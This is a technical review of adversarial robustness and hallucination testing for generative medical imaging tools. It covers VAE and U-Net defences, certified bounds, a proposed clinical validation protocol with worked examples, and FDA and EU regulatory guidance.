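Variational autoencoders already add noise to the latent during training, and developers can strengthen its effect. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) explains why this might help. Without noise, nothing in training forces similar images to have similar latents, so the model can behave like a lookup table in which a tiny change to the latent retrieves a completely different picture. With noise, the decoder has to produce the same image from slightly different latents, so nearby latents come to represent similar images.

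One method adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the numbers in the latent, which also makes the encoder noisier. Its developers tested it on computer-generated shapes, chairs and faces by searching for small input changes that would give one image the latent of another. The search became less successful as they increased the penalty's weight, but it often became more successful again at very high weights.

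This defence does not guarantee robustness, and it reduces image quality. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, trained models with the same penalty on handwritten digits. The mean squared error of the reconstructions rose from 579 without extra weight to 828 with a weight of 2 and 1,686 with a weight of 10. The gain in robustness was also inconsistent. Under the larger of two attack budgets, the penalty raised the similarity between clean and perturbed outputs from 0.36 to 0.46 on digits but lowered the similarity from 0.47 to 0.42 on pictures of clothing.

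Willetts and colleagues report better results from applying the penalty to a model with several levels of latents. The model was harder to attack, and its reconstructions were about as good as those of an ordinary variational autoencoder, or better. A medical developer would still need to check small lesions separately, because a model can be stable without reproducing them. For example, a tool that returned the same average brain for every patient would be perfectly stable but would miss each patient's lesions.

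### Adversarial training and architecture search

Adversarial training perturbs some of the training scans to increase the model's error, then trains the model to give the correct output anyway. Calivá and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the loss of small features in knee MRI. The method makes the model resist the kind of perturbation used in training but doesn't guarantee that it will resist others.

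Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RobMedNAS*, tested adversarial training on a medical translation task, computing a head CT from an MRI. They had same-day scans from 79 patients, of whom seven formed the test set. Their networks were U-Nets, and they perturbed the input MRI, not a latent. The attack takes a single step:

$$S_{\text{adv}} = S + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_S\, l(S, T)\big),$$

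where $S$ is the MRI, $T$ the real CT and $l$ the error. In the main results $\varepsilon$ was 0.06, so every pixel moved by 6% of the standard deviation of the scan's brightness. For adversarial training, they replaced about half of the scans with versions perturbed at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

They also looked for network designs that resist the attack without special training. Their search could vary the depth, the filters and the connections, which gave about $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ possible designs. Each run tried 200 of them, training each one briefly on data from six patients. RobMedNAS-R picked the 200 at random, while RobMedNAS-T used earlier results to choose the next design. They ran each method 15 times, trained its 15 winning designs on the full training set and reported the most robust one.

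| Network | Bone Dice, clean | Bone Dice, attacked | Brain error, clean | Brain error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed U-Net | 0.786 | 0.539 | 44 | 75 |
| Same design, adversarial training | 0.775 | 0.742 | 51 | 54 |
| Best of 15 random designs | 0.754 | 0.651 | 53 | 63 |
| RobMedNAS-R | 0.801 | 0.678 | 47 | 63 |
| RobMedNAS-T | 0.782 | 0.712 | 44 | 51 |

Adversarial training protected the bone almost completely from this attack but raised the average error in the brain on clean scans from 44 to 51. RobMedNAS-T protected the bone somewhat less but avoided nearly all of that increase in error. The paper's text overstates one advantage of RobMedNAS-T, reporting that its clean bone Dice is 0.03 higher than that of the adversarially trained network, when the paper's table shows a difference of 0.007.

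Zhang and colleagues chose the winning design by its robustness on the test patients, so its score is probably too high. If chance moved each design's score by a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 15 would look about 0.035 better than it is. The 15 random designs had the same advantage, but the hand-designed networks did not. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the 0.17 gain over the ordinary hand-designed network, and the winning design stayed ahead on average when the researchers retrained it from 11 different sets of starting weights.

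The other problem is that the attack takes only one step. A single full-sized step finds the worst change if the network responds linearly, but it can overshoot if the response curves. A network trained against single-step attacks can also learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to attacks with several steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step methods could be more effective. The attacked scores in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on these networks' worst-case performance.

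### Correcting the latent by sampling

Kuzina and colleagues leave training unchanged and correct the latent when the model runs. They suspected that a perturbation works by giving the image a latent that is improbable for that image. Their defence starts from the encoder's latent and uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random sampling method guided by gradients, to move towards latents $z$ for which

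$$U(z) = -\ln p(x|z) - \ln p(z)$$

is low. The left-hand term is large if the decoded image differs from the input $x$, and the other is large if the latent is unusual. A faint perturbation hardly changes the image itself, so it should hardly change which latents are probable, even if it fools the encoder.

They prove a bound on the distance between the corrected latents of a perturbed image $x^a$ and the encoder's latents for the original $x$:

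$$\text{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x^a),\, q(z|x)\big] \le \text{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x^a),\, p(z|x^a)\big] + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big]} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution of latents, $q^{(t)}$ the distribution after $t$ sampling steps, $p$ the correct distribution according to the model, and $\delta$ the perturbation. TV and KL both measure how much two distributions differ, and TV is a distance that runs from 0 to 1. The terms on the right stand for unfinished sampling, the encoder's ordinary inaccuracy, and an error that vanishes as the perturbation shrinks.

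This bound explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee safety. The last term is known to be small only for extremely small perturbations. The middle term reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2, and the bound then rules nothing out. An encoder with thousands of latent dimensions could easily be that inaccurate.

The correction worked well on simple images against attacks that ignored the defence. At the larger budget, it raised the similarity between clean and perturbed outputs from 0.36 to 0.76 on digits and from 0.19 to 0.90 on coloured digits. On clothing, similarity rose less, from 0.47 to 0.54.

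Kuzina and colleagues say the defence does not reduce performance on unperturbed images. This is true of reconstruction error, which fell from 579 to 478 on digits. But the defence lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used the latents of unperturbed images, from 90% to 76% on digits and from 78% to 56% on clothing. Sampling is also slow. For NVAE on face photographs, 1,000 steps took 63 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 seconds without the defence. At that rate, a scan of 182 slices, processed one at a time, would take more than three hours.

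The method would need changes for image translation because it compares the decoded image with the input, which makes sense if both are MRIs but not if the output is a CT. In a latent diffusion editor, a tester could apply the method to the autoencoder before denoising begins, because at that stage the decoder returns the same type of image as the input.

### How the sampling defence fared under adaptive attack

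Kuzina and colleagues tested an adaptive attack themselves, including the sampler in the search and trying to push the corrected latents as far apart as possible. At small budgets, the perturbed digits looked almost identical to the originals, and the outputs were about as similar as the inputs. At large budgets, the search turned a 4 into a 0 or a 9, and the output changed too, as it should. They concluded that the defence makes attacks much harder, even for an attacker who knows about it.

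The adaptive attack's result at small budgets looks suspicious. It seems to have done less damage than the simpler attack, which ignored the sampler but still lowered the similarity of the digit outputs to 0.88 at a budget of 0.1. Since the adaptive attack had more information, this suggests its search was faulty. A likely cause, described by Kuzina and colleagues, is that the sampler takes a different random path after every update, so the gradient keeps changing. Averaging the gradient over 100 sampler runs at each step would reduce this randomness about tenfold, but would require much more computation.

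Ramanaik and colleagues later used GRILL to attack the same kind of defence on natural images. The attack optimised one perturbation for all the images to maximise the output change after the defence had acted. Comparing their results with and without the defence shows how much damage the defence prevented at each model's largest budget.

| Model | Damage prevented, simpler search | Damage prevented, GRILL |
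|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 19% | 0.5% |
| DiffAE | 0% | 0% |
| TC-VAE | 28% | 14% |
| β-VAE | 53% | 17% |
| MAE | 7% | 7% |

The defence prevents about a sixth of the damage GRILL does to β-VAE, but a reviewer who saw only the simpler search would conclude that it prevents half. On NVAE it prevents almost none, and GRILL's perturbation changed the output 78% to 102% more than the simpler search's did at the three budgets tested. MAE showed no such contrast, probably because its latent has no random component for the sampler to model.

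Testing at one attack budget isn't enough to show that a model is robust. With the defence on, GRILL changed DiffAE's output by 31 at a budget of 0.21 and by 96 at 0.25, so the defence could have looked successful if testing had stopped at 0.21.

Part of the remaining change could come from the sampler, since two runs on the same clean image also differ. A control without perturbation would measure this variation. The variation would not explain why GRILL did so much more damage than the simpler search on NVAE, because the sampler was the same for both attacks.

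### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. It covers every possible search, including adaptive ones. One way to get such a bound is to limit how strongly the encoder and decoder can amplify a change. Kuzina and colleagues cite work by Barrett and colleagues (2022) that does this for variational autoencoders. If the encoder stretches any change by a factor of at most $L_E$ and the decoder by at most $L_D$, then

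$$\|D(E(x+\delta)) - D(E(x))\|_2 \le L_D L_E \|\delta\|_2.$$

Suppose $L_E = 2$, $L_D = 10$ and the perturbation has length 4. The output can then change by at most 80. Removing a 5-by-5-pixel lesion that is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings requires a change of length 100, so no permitted perturbation can erase it completely, but one could still fade it by up to 80%.

Such bounds can be far larger than the true maximum. In the earlier example with two numbers, the encoder's largest factor was 2 and the decoder's was 1,000, which gives a bound of 2,000 for a perturbation of length 1. The true maximum was 10, because the two factors applied to different numbers.

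Keeping a tool's amplification low to get a good certificate can also limit what the tool can show. If a lesion changes the MRI by a length of 20 and should change the synthetic CT by 100, the tool has to amplify that difference fivefold. If the developer keeps the total factor below 5, the tool can't render the lesion correctly. A certificate also covers only changes from the tool's ordinary output. If the lesion is already missing from that output, the certificate only shows that small perturbations won't bring all of it back.

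Buğday and colleagues think that detecting or preventing hallucinations will require certified methods, because attackers have often defeated uncertified ones. They mention denoised smoothing as one option. This method adds noise to many copies of the input, removes the noise from each copy, runs the model on the cleaned copies and combines the outputs. When the outputs are images, combining them could blur small lesions. None of the studies cited here certifies a medical image generator.

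### The dispute over MRI and CT reconstruction

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than the classical methods they replace. Antun and colleagues (2020) reported in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* that networks are unstable. According to Buğday and colleagues, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) found networks resilient to adversarial perturbations and claimed that total variation, a classical method, is provably robust. But Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) found that the networks they tested, UNet and E2E-VarNet, were vulnerable, and so were classical methods, including total variation. Buğday and colleagues think the literature as a whole favours the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but they see no consensus.

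Gottschling and colleagues (2025) approached the question mathematically, in *The troublesome kernel*, and their main results apply to many reconstruction methods, not only networks. A simplified version of the argument needs just two images, $x$ with a lesion and $x'$ without. A method that reconstructs both correctly has to amplify the difference between their measurements by

$$\frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|A(x - x')\|}.$$

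If a lesion changes the image by 100 but the measurements by only 0.5, a ratio of 200, then a measurement error of length 0.5 in the right direction can add or remove the lesion. A method that never shows such lesions avoids this instability, but it misses them when they are present. Higher performance can therefore bring a higher risk of hallucination.

The theorem helps reconcile the other findings because it ties instability to how much hard-to-measure detail a method tries to recover. A neural network that tries to recover little of this detail could therefore be more stable than a classical method that tries to recover more. Buğday and colleagues also cite FIRENETs, a family of neural networks with proven stability, so instability is not inherent to neural networks.

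A fair comparison between methods also requires perturbations tailored to each one, as in the tests by Darestani and colleagues. A test that finds the worst noise for a network and then applies the same noise to a classical method will favour the classical method, because nobody has searched for the noise that most affects the classical method.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "robust" means. A stability proof typically shows that the output changes by no more than some multiple of the perturbation. If the multiple is 20, noise of 1% can still change the image by 20%. Genzel and colleagues could therefore be right that total variation is provably robust, even if Darestani and colleagues are also right that it is vulnerable.

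Differences in training and scoring could account for more of it. A network trained on noisy measurements may resist noise better than one trained on clean measurements, and the average error over a whole image can be low even when a ligament has changed. Heckel and colleagues later judged the evidence inconclusive, which still seems the fairest summary. A decisive comparison would search for failures separately for each method, use the same budget, and count lost and invented lesions in the same way.

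### Do worst-case perturbations occur in patients?

Critics of adversarial testing object that scanner noise, unlike an attack, isn't aimed at a model's weaknesses. If ordinary variation spreads evenly over a latent of 16,384 numbers, a change of length 8 typically moves the latent by 0.0625 along any chosen direction. A lesion that disappears after a move of 2 in one direction would then almost never disappear in ordinary use.

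Real scans vary more in some latent directions than in others. If a patient moves or has a metal implant, many latent values may change together. Suppose repeat scans are normally distributed along a harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A failure that starts 2 units along that direction would then occur in about 2.3% of them.

Gottschling and colleagues also reply on theoretical grounds that hallucinations have a non-zero probability. That probability could still be tiny, so this is a weak reason to worry about patients. Liu and colleagues' test with random starting noise is more persuasive, because everyday objects that their search could remove also went missing in ordinary use.

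For a medical tool, the question is how often ordinary variation lands near a failure that the search found. A tester could measure this with patients who have several scans from the same session and a real reference image:

1. Starting from each patient's first scan, search for the smallest latent change that removes or adds a lesion. Record its length $f$ and its direction.
2. Encode the patient's other scans and measure how far each has moved in that direction, as a share of $f$.
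3. Run the tool on those scans and compare the outputs with the reference. Count how often the same lesion disappears or the same false one appears.
4. Compare patients with a small $f$ to patients with a large one.

If, for example, the tool loses the lesion on a repeat scan for 12 of the 100 patients with the smallest $f$ but only one of the 100 with the largest, the search has identified real risk. If the tool fails equally often in both groups, the search does little to predict failures in ordinary use, and the critics are right about that tool. Few hospitals have many repeat scans, so the tester may have to simulate them by adding movement and realistic scanner noise to existing scans. None of the studies cited here has done this experiment with a medical image generator.

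### A checklist applied to RobMedNAS

Zhang and colleagues claim that RobMedNAS makes U-Nets more resilient to adversarial perturbations without reducing accuracy. This claim is good to practise on because they report their methods clearly.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which system and patients? | 2D U-Nets that compute a CT from a head MRI; seven test patients from one institution |
| Which perturbations? | Changes to the input MRI, up to 0.06 standard deviations per pixel in the main results and 0.2 in a further test |
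| How thorough was the search? | One step from one starting point, with one objective |
| Did it account for the defence? | Yes, it used the gradients of the network under attack |
| Did other kinds of search agree? | Random noise was the only other test |
| Did a very large budget defeat every network? | No such test; the adversarially trained network still did well at 0.2 |
| Did the final score come from new patients? | No, the same seven patients decided which design won |
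| What counted as a failure? | Nothing specific; the scores were Dice and average error over whole tissue regions |
| What did robustness cost on clean scans? | Very little: bone Dice was 0.782 against 0.786, and brain error was 44 for both networks |

The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on these patients, the chosen design resisted a one-step attack much better than the hand-designed network and was about as accurate on ordinary scans. Anyone with the trained networks could test the broader claim by running a 100-step search from ten starting points on new patients.

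## Putting the test into a clinical validation protocol

Researchers have no standard protocol for finding hallucinations in generated medical images and measuring how often they occur, and Safari and colleagues call for more work to develop one. The eight steps below are a proposed protocol for image translation and editing tools, where each output represents a real patient. They combine a latent-space search to find rare failures with more familiar tests to measure how often common ones occur.

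| Step | Failure it can catch that the other steps miss |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the intended use and the harmful errors | An error that nobody would otherwise count, such as a uniform shift in CT values |
| 2. Collect cases with independently confirmed findings | A lesion that the tool loses every time, with or without a perturbation |
| 3. Test ordinary variation | A failure that occurs only on some scanners or some repeat scans |
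| 4. Perturb the latent, first at random and then with a search | A weak direction that none of the ordinary scans happened to reach |
| 5. Run the automatic checks | Damage to an image that goes straight into a calculation without anyone reading it |
| 6. Give the images to blinded readers | A convincing error that misleads the people who will use the tool |
| 7. Apply acceptance rules fixed in advance | A bad result that the team would otherwise explain away |
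| 8. Monitor the tool and retest it after each update | A failure that a new scanner or software version introduces later |

### Defining the errors and collecting the cases

The hypothetical tool from the earlier robustness claim computes a FLAIR brain image from T1 and T2 scans. If neurologists use its images to check whether adults with multiple sclerosis have new lesions, a harmful error is a lost or invented lesion of 3 mm or more, or a change in a lesion's size that looks like growth. A small error in the brightness of the skull does no harm here but could matter in a synthetic CT for radiotherapy. The doctors who will use the images should help write the list of harmful errors, since a developer may not know which details affect treatment.

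The test cases need findings that someone has confirmed without looking at the tool's output. For this tool, two radiologists could mark the lesions on each patient's real FLAIR scan. A biopsy or a later scan might confirm a tumour. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends that the people who establish the true findings not see the tool's results, and that developers not see the test data.

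A series of ordinary patients will contain few rare lesions. If 15 of 150 patients have a brainstem lesion and the tool preserves all 15, its true failure rate on such lesions could still be as high as 18% (95% upper bound). The team should therefore add cases with small and rare lesions, then correct for the unusual mix when it estimates the overall rate. If half of the test patients have only small lesions, compared with 10% in the clinic, and the tool fails on 8% of those patients but on no others, the raw failure rate is 4% but the expected rate in the clinic is 0.8%. The team also needs patients without lesions, because an invented lesion does the most harm in someone who has none.

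Several lesions from one patient are not independent evidence, because a tool that handles a scan badly may lose all of them. If 150 lesions come from 30 patients, and results for lesions in the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 50 independent lesions. The FDA recommends statistical methods that account for this, such as bootstrap resampling.

FDA also warns that a quality-control program may discard difficult cases as poor-quality images. Suppose the FLAIR tool refuses 10 of 150 scans and makes no harmful errors on the other 140. Counting only those 140 gives a failure rate of zero. FDA suggests a worst-case calculation that treats every refused scan as a failure, which here gives 6.7%.

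### From ordinary variation to the latent search

Step 3 measures how much the output varies when the patient hasn't changed. FDA distinguishes repeatability, the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement under different, prespecified conditions. For the FLAIR tool, the team can run the tool on one scan with several random seeds, then on a second scan from the same session, and then on a scan from the other scanner model that the claim covers. This might show that the tool loses lesions only on scanner B, a failure that a latent search on scans from scanner A could miss. Repeat scans make the estimate for each patient more precise, but the sample size for 1,500 scans of 150 patients is still 150.

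Step 4 uses a budget based on repeat scans. The tester tries random latent changes first because they take little computation and provide a control for the search. For each failure the search finds, the tester also looks for a permitted input scan that reproduces it. The team should save every perturbed latent, random seed and output so someone else can check the result and repeat the test on the next version.

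### What checks and readers notice

The automatic checks in step 5 are the tool's own warnings and any hospital software that inspects its outputs. The team should set the thresholds for these checks before the test, and run the checks on ordinary outputs as well as perturbed ones to count false alarms. If the tool has to withstand a deliberate attacker, the search should also look for perturbations that evade the checks. Dietrich and colleagues note that radiologists may not be able to see such attacks.

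For step 6, radiologists read a mixture of ordinary and perturbed outputs without knowing which are which. Most of the images should be ordinary, since readers who expect many faulty images will probably look harder than they would at work. Each radiologist reads every output twice, several weeks apart, once on its own and once beside the T1 and T2 source scans. Half the radiologists see the source scans in the first reading and half in the second, so that memory doesn't favour either condition.

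The difference between the two readings shows how much the source scans help. They may not help much, because some lesions are hard to see on T1 or T2, which is one reason doctors want a FLAIR image. The team should decide whether a failure counts as silent based on how radiologists will read the images in practice. If they will normally see only the synthetic image, the reading without the source scans is the relevant one.

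The FDA makes a related distinction between a tool's performance on its own and that of the "human-AI team". For imaging tools that help doctors make decisions, it describes reader studies as the usual main evidence. But a synthetic CT that goes directly into a dose calculation may have no reader, in which case every harmful error the automatic checks miss is a silent failure.

### Fixing the acceptance rules in advance

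The team should write its acceptance rules before seeing any results. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that a lost lesion was too small to matter, or that a difficult patient didn't belong in the study. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers specify the study protocol and statistical analysis beforehand and not adjust the model in response to the test data.

The team might choose these rules for the FLAIR tool:

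- On ordinary scans, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful errors must be below 2%.
- Under the worst-case search, silent failures may affect at most 5% of patients.
- Checks and readers together may wrongly flag at most 10% of ordinary outputs.

The first rule determines how many patients the test needs. If the true failure rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ patients would be $0.98^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 149$. A limit of 1% needs 299 patients without a failure, or 473 if one failure occurs. These counts use a one-sided 95% bound. FDA typically evaluates a study's main results with two-sided 95% intervals, which would raise the count for the 2% limit from 149 to 183.

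The 5% in the second rule is a judgement, and none of the studies cited here supports a particular figure. A reasonable limit depends on how much harm the error does and whether doctors will act on the image alone. Regulators haven't settled such questions for generative tools either. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a paper in which the FDA asks for outside advice on sample sizes, and criticises it for not discussing how manufacturers should define the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow.

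### A worked example with 150 patients

Suppose the team tests the FLAIR tool on 150 patients, each with at least one confirmed lesion. On ordinary scans, the tool makes no harmful errors. The true rate could still be about 2%, because

$$1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.020.$$

This is the 95% upper bound, so the tool narrowly passes the first rule. Random latent changes of the permitted length cause no harmful errors either. The team then searches for each patient's worst latent change.

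| Result of the worst-case search | Patients |
|---|---|
| The search causes a harmful error | 45 |
| The automatic checks flag it | 16 |
| The checks miss it, but readers flag it | 11 |
| Neither flags it | 18 |

The 18 unflagged errors are silent failures. The search produced them in 12% of patients, so the tool fails the second rule. The same search on another 150 similar patients could plausibly give a figure from about 8% to 18%, and a better search might find more. The original claim was that in at least 99% of patients, no permitted latent change removes or adds a lesion. This is clearly false, since the search found such a change in 30%.

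The search chose the worst permitted change for each person, so the 12% is not the rate of silent failures to expect among patients. Suppose only one in 1,000 fresh scans of these 18 patients would come close enough to the patient's harmful change to cause a silent failure. If no other failures occurred, silent failures would affect about one scan in 8,300 overall. If the harmful changes resemble a common kind of patient movement, the rate could be much higher. The search doesn't show which is true, and the 150 ordinary scans only rule out rates above about 2%.

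The checks and readers flagged 27 of the 45 harmful errors, or 60%. This rate must be compared with the false alarm rate, because flagging 60% of all images at random would also catch about 27 of the errors. If the checks and readers flagged only 6 of the 150 ordinary outputs, or 4%, their warnings are informative and the tool passes the third rule.

Readers noticed 11 of the errors when they had the T1 and T2 scans. If they had noticed only 4 without those scans, there would be 25 silent failures instead of 18, and the hospital would have a good reason to always display the source scans beside the synthetic one.

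The team could now retrain the model, add a check for the kind of lesion that disappeared, or limit the tool to uses in which such a loss does little harm. Before accepting a retrained model or a new check, it should repeat the search with any new check included, and on new patients because the first 150 have already influenced the design. It should also test the tool on ordinary scans from more patients with the lesion types that were easiest to remove in the search.

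### Monitoring and retesting

A tool that passed every test can still start to fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes a scanning protocol or begins to treat different patients. Monitoring the number of automatic warnings can reveal some of these problems, but a silent failure triggers no warning. The hospital therefore also needs to acquire the real scan for a random sample of patients and compare it with the synthetic one.

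A hospital that checks only a few patients can take a long time to find a rare fault. If the tool fails in 1% of patients and the hospital checks 20 a month, it has an 18% chance of seeing a failure in the first month and a 91% chance within a year. The hospital can find the fault sooner by checking more patients with small lesions, or by comparing the synthetic image with the real one whenever a patient later has a full scan for another reason.

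FDA suggests that a monitoring plan cover changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, and explain how the manufacturer will fix problems and tell users about them. It recognises that testing before release may not control every risk, because the conditions of use can change. But FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing product, unless the rules for that type of device include one.

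The team should retest the system after any update, even one that changes only the number of denoising steps or the image-resizing program. They should first rerun the saved failures. If these no longer occur, the update may have fixed the fault or only moved the weak direction elsewhere in the latent space, so the team should also run a new search on the updated version.

Manufacturers can agree some updates with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that an authorised plan lets a manufacturer update AI software without a new marketing application for each change it covers. For an image generator, the plan would be a natural place to commit to running a new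 latent search before each release, with the same acceptance rules.

### The DREAM report on nuclear medicine

Xia and colleagues published their recommendations on hallucinations in the DREAM report, a position paper on AI tools for PET and SPECT. These scans show how a radioactive tracer spreads through the body. The report covers image enhancement, translation and attenuation correction, which adjusts for radiation that the body absorbs before it reaches the detector.

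Xia and colleagues define a hallucination as an AI-fabricated abnormality or artefact that looks realistic but departs from the patient's true anatomy or function. If no true image is available, a structure that the measurements don't support also counts. They call large, implausible errors, such as an extra organ, "delusions". They exclude "illusions", which include uniform brightness errors and lost lesions, from the definition but regard them as clinically significant.

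If all 18 silent failures in the example were lost lesions, a hospital that counted only hallucinations in this narrow sense would report none of them. One example in the DREAM report is hard to classify. A PET image computed from an MRI showed falsely high glucose uptake in the temporoparietal lobe, which Xia and colleagues say could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's usually *lowers* uptake in this region, so the false signal might hide the disease instead of imitating it.

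They group the causes of hallucinations under data, learning and model design:

- **Data.** The clinic's scans may differ from the training scans, noise may leave several plausible images to choose from, or the input or prompt may be faulty.
- **Learning.** Many different models can fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data shows which of them will be right about a new patient.
- **Model design.** The network may be poor at extracting the relevant features from an image.

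The learning problem is a good reason to retest after retraining, since a new version with the same average accuracy may invent different things.

The evaluation methods Xia and colleagues describe depend on what data the tester has. With a matched real image, the tester can compute a hallucination index by adding noise to the real image until it is as noisy as the tool's output, then measuring how much the two images' statistical distributions differ. The tester can also use radiomics to compare numerical features, such as texture, in a chosen region. Xia and colleagues caution that radiomics also responds to lost lesions and brightness errors, which is a drawback for their definition of hallucination but an advantage for a test that counts every harmful error.

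If there is no matched image, the tester can compare the network's internal features for an output with those in a bank of examples free of hallucinations. A large distance to the nearest examples suggests a problem. A hospital could use this method to monitor one tool over time, but not to compare tools, because each network has its own features.

Xia and colleagues also recommend clinical tasks and expert review. A 5-point rating alone doesn't show what went wrong, so they suggest the expert also draw a box around any suspected hallucination and describe it briefly. They warn that even experienced readers may miss hallucinations without a reference image. Automatic detectors might reduce the workload, but they need annotated training examples, and Xia and colleagues know of no such dataset for nuclear medicine.

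To reduce hallucinations, the DREAM report recommends more varied training data, clear limits on use, averaging over several runs, and anatomical constraints on the model. Hospitals should document the hallucinations they find and report them through postmarket surveillance. Xia and colleagues also propose minimum standards based on measured hallucinations, such as a lowest acceptable dose for scans that AI will denoise.

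They list disturbed inputs as a possible cause, but none of their evaluation methods searches for the worst disturbance. Adding a latent search would do this, and their boxes and descriptions would be a practical way to record the results.

### What regulators require and what they advise

In the United States, FDA guidance is not legally binding. Manufacturers' legal duties include managing risks under the quality-system rules and reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Devices that count as "cyber devices" must also meet legal cybersecurity requirements. None of these rules specifically requires manufacturers to search an image generator's latent space.

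The 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising it and drafting separate guidance on generative AI. In the draft, FDA recommends that, where the risk justifies it, manufacturers test how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. It also notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, lighting changes and random noise.

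The draft's cybersecurity section comes closer to adversarial testing. It lists "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, and suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as possible defences. It also calls for penetration testing and for fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software. Fuzz testing could easily miss an adversarial scan, because the scan is a valid image file. Neither this section nor the appendix on performance validation mentions latent-space tests or adversarial tests of image generators.

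FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance that replaced the June 2025 version. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA issued the new version to align the guidance with new quality-management rules, using a procedure intended for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

In August 2026, FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices enabled by generative AI. The paper defines these as devices whose output or function depends integrally on generative AI, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A latent diffusion tool that computes FLAIR images seems to qualify. FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is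 neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers.

Lenz describes the paper's two-part approach to testing before release. The first part, benchmarking, would use reusable tests and datasets. The second, clinical confirmation, would then show how the device performs with real users and patients. Confirmation could include a retrospective study on real patients' data, a prospective study, or "shadow deployment", which usually means running the tool without using its results for care. After release, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review a sample of outputs.

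Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper recognises the risk of hallucinations that look entirely credible. But the benchmarks it describes cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability, and these suit a chatbot better than a program that generates MRI images. A latent-space search could fit under benchmarking, although Lenz's summary doesn't mention one.

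The Medical Device Regulation, which is binding in the European Union, requires manufacturers to design software for repeatable and reliable performance and to follow the state of the art in risk management, verification and validation (Annex I). They must also carry out a clinical evaluation and monitor their devices after sale. The regulation doesn't name adversarial or latent-space testing, but a manufacturer could use either as part of its evidence.

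Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples"). An encoder attack on a scan fits this description, but a direct latent perturbation is not an input in the usual sense, and the article doesn't mention image generators. Medical imaging software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the medical device rules.

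These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date should apply to medical devices, because it is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Testing without access to the latent

A hospital that buys a closed product can usually submit scans and see the results, but can't access the product's latent space. It can still run most of the protocol, including tests of ordinary variation, the automatic checks and the blinded reading. It should use a separate copy of the software if possible, so that altered images don't enter patients' records, and check that its contract allows such tests.

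The simplest test is to run the same scan many times. If the output changes, the tool draws new random noise on each run, and the hospital can count how often a known lesion disappears. If the output never changes, the tool probably uses a fixed seed or has no random step. The hospital can then submit repeat scans of the same patient and copies of the original scan with small rotations, shifts and realistic noise.

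The tester can add an artificial lesion to the source scans and check whether it appears in the output, then make the lesion gradually smaller or fainter to find when the tool stops showing it. The lesion has to look realistic on every source scan. If it appears on T2 but not on T1, for example, the tool may be right to leave it out.

A search without gradients is possible if it varies only a few settings, such as the angle, the position and the noise level. At 30 seconds per run, 1,000 runs take about eight hours for one patient and a week for 20 patients. The search may find failures that matter in practice, because real scans vary in these ways. But it covers only a tiny part of the possible changes, so the hospital can't conclude from a clean result that the latent has no weak direction. If the product uses a public encoder, perturbations found on that encoder may reveal more failures.

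For everything else, the hospital depends on the vendor. A useful first source on a US product is the public summary of its FDA submission. FDA recommends in its draft that this summary include the type of model, its limitations, the development and validation data, and any plans for updates. The hospital should then ask the vendor to report:

- the exact version and settings it tested, and whether the encoder is public;
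- the number of patients, with separate results for small and rare lesions;
- the perturbation budget and how the vendor chose it;
- the objective, the number of steps and starting points, and whether the search included the tool's own checks;
- the number of patients with at least one harmful error, and how many of these errors a permitted input scan reproduced;
- the number of errors that the checks and readers missed, along with their false alarms on ordinary scans;
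- the tests it will repeat after each update, and when it will tell hospitals about the results.

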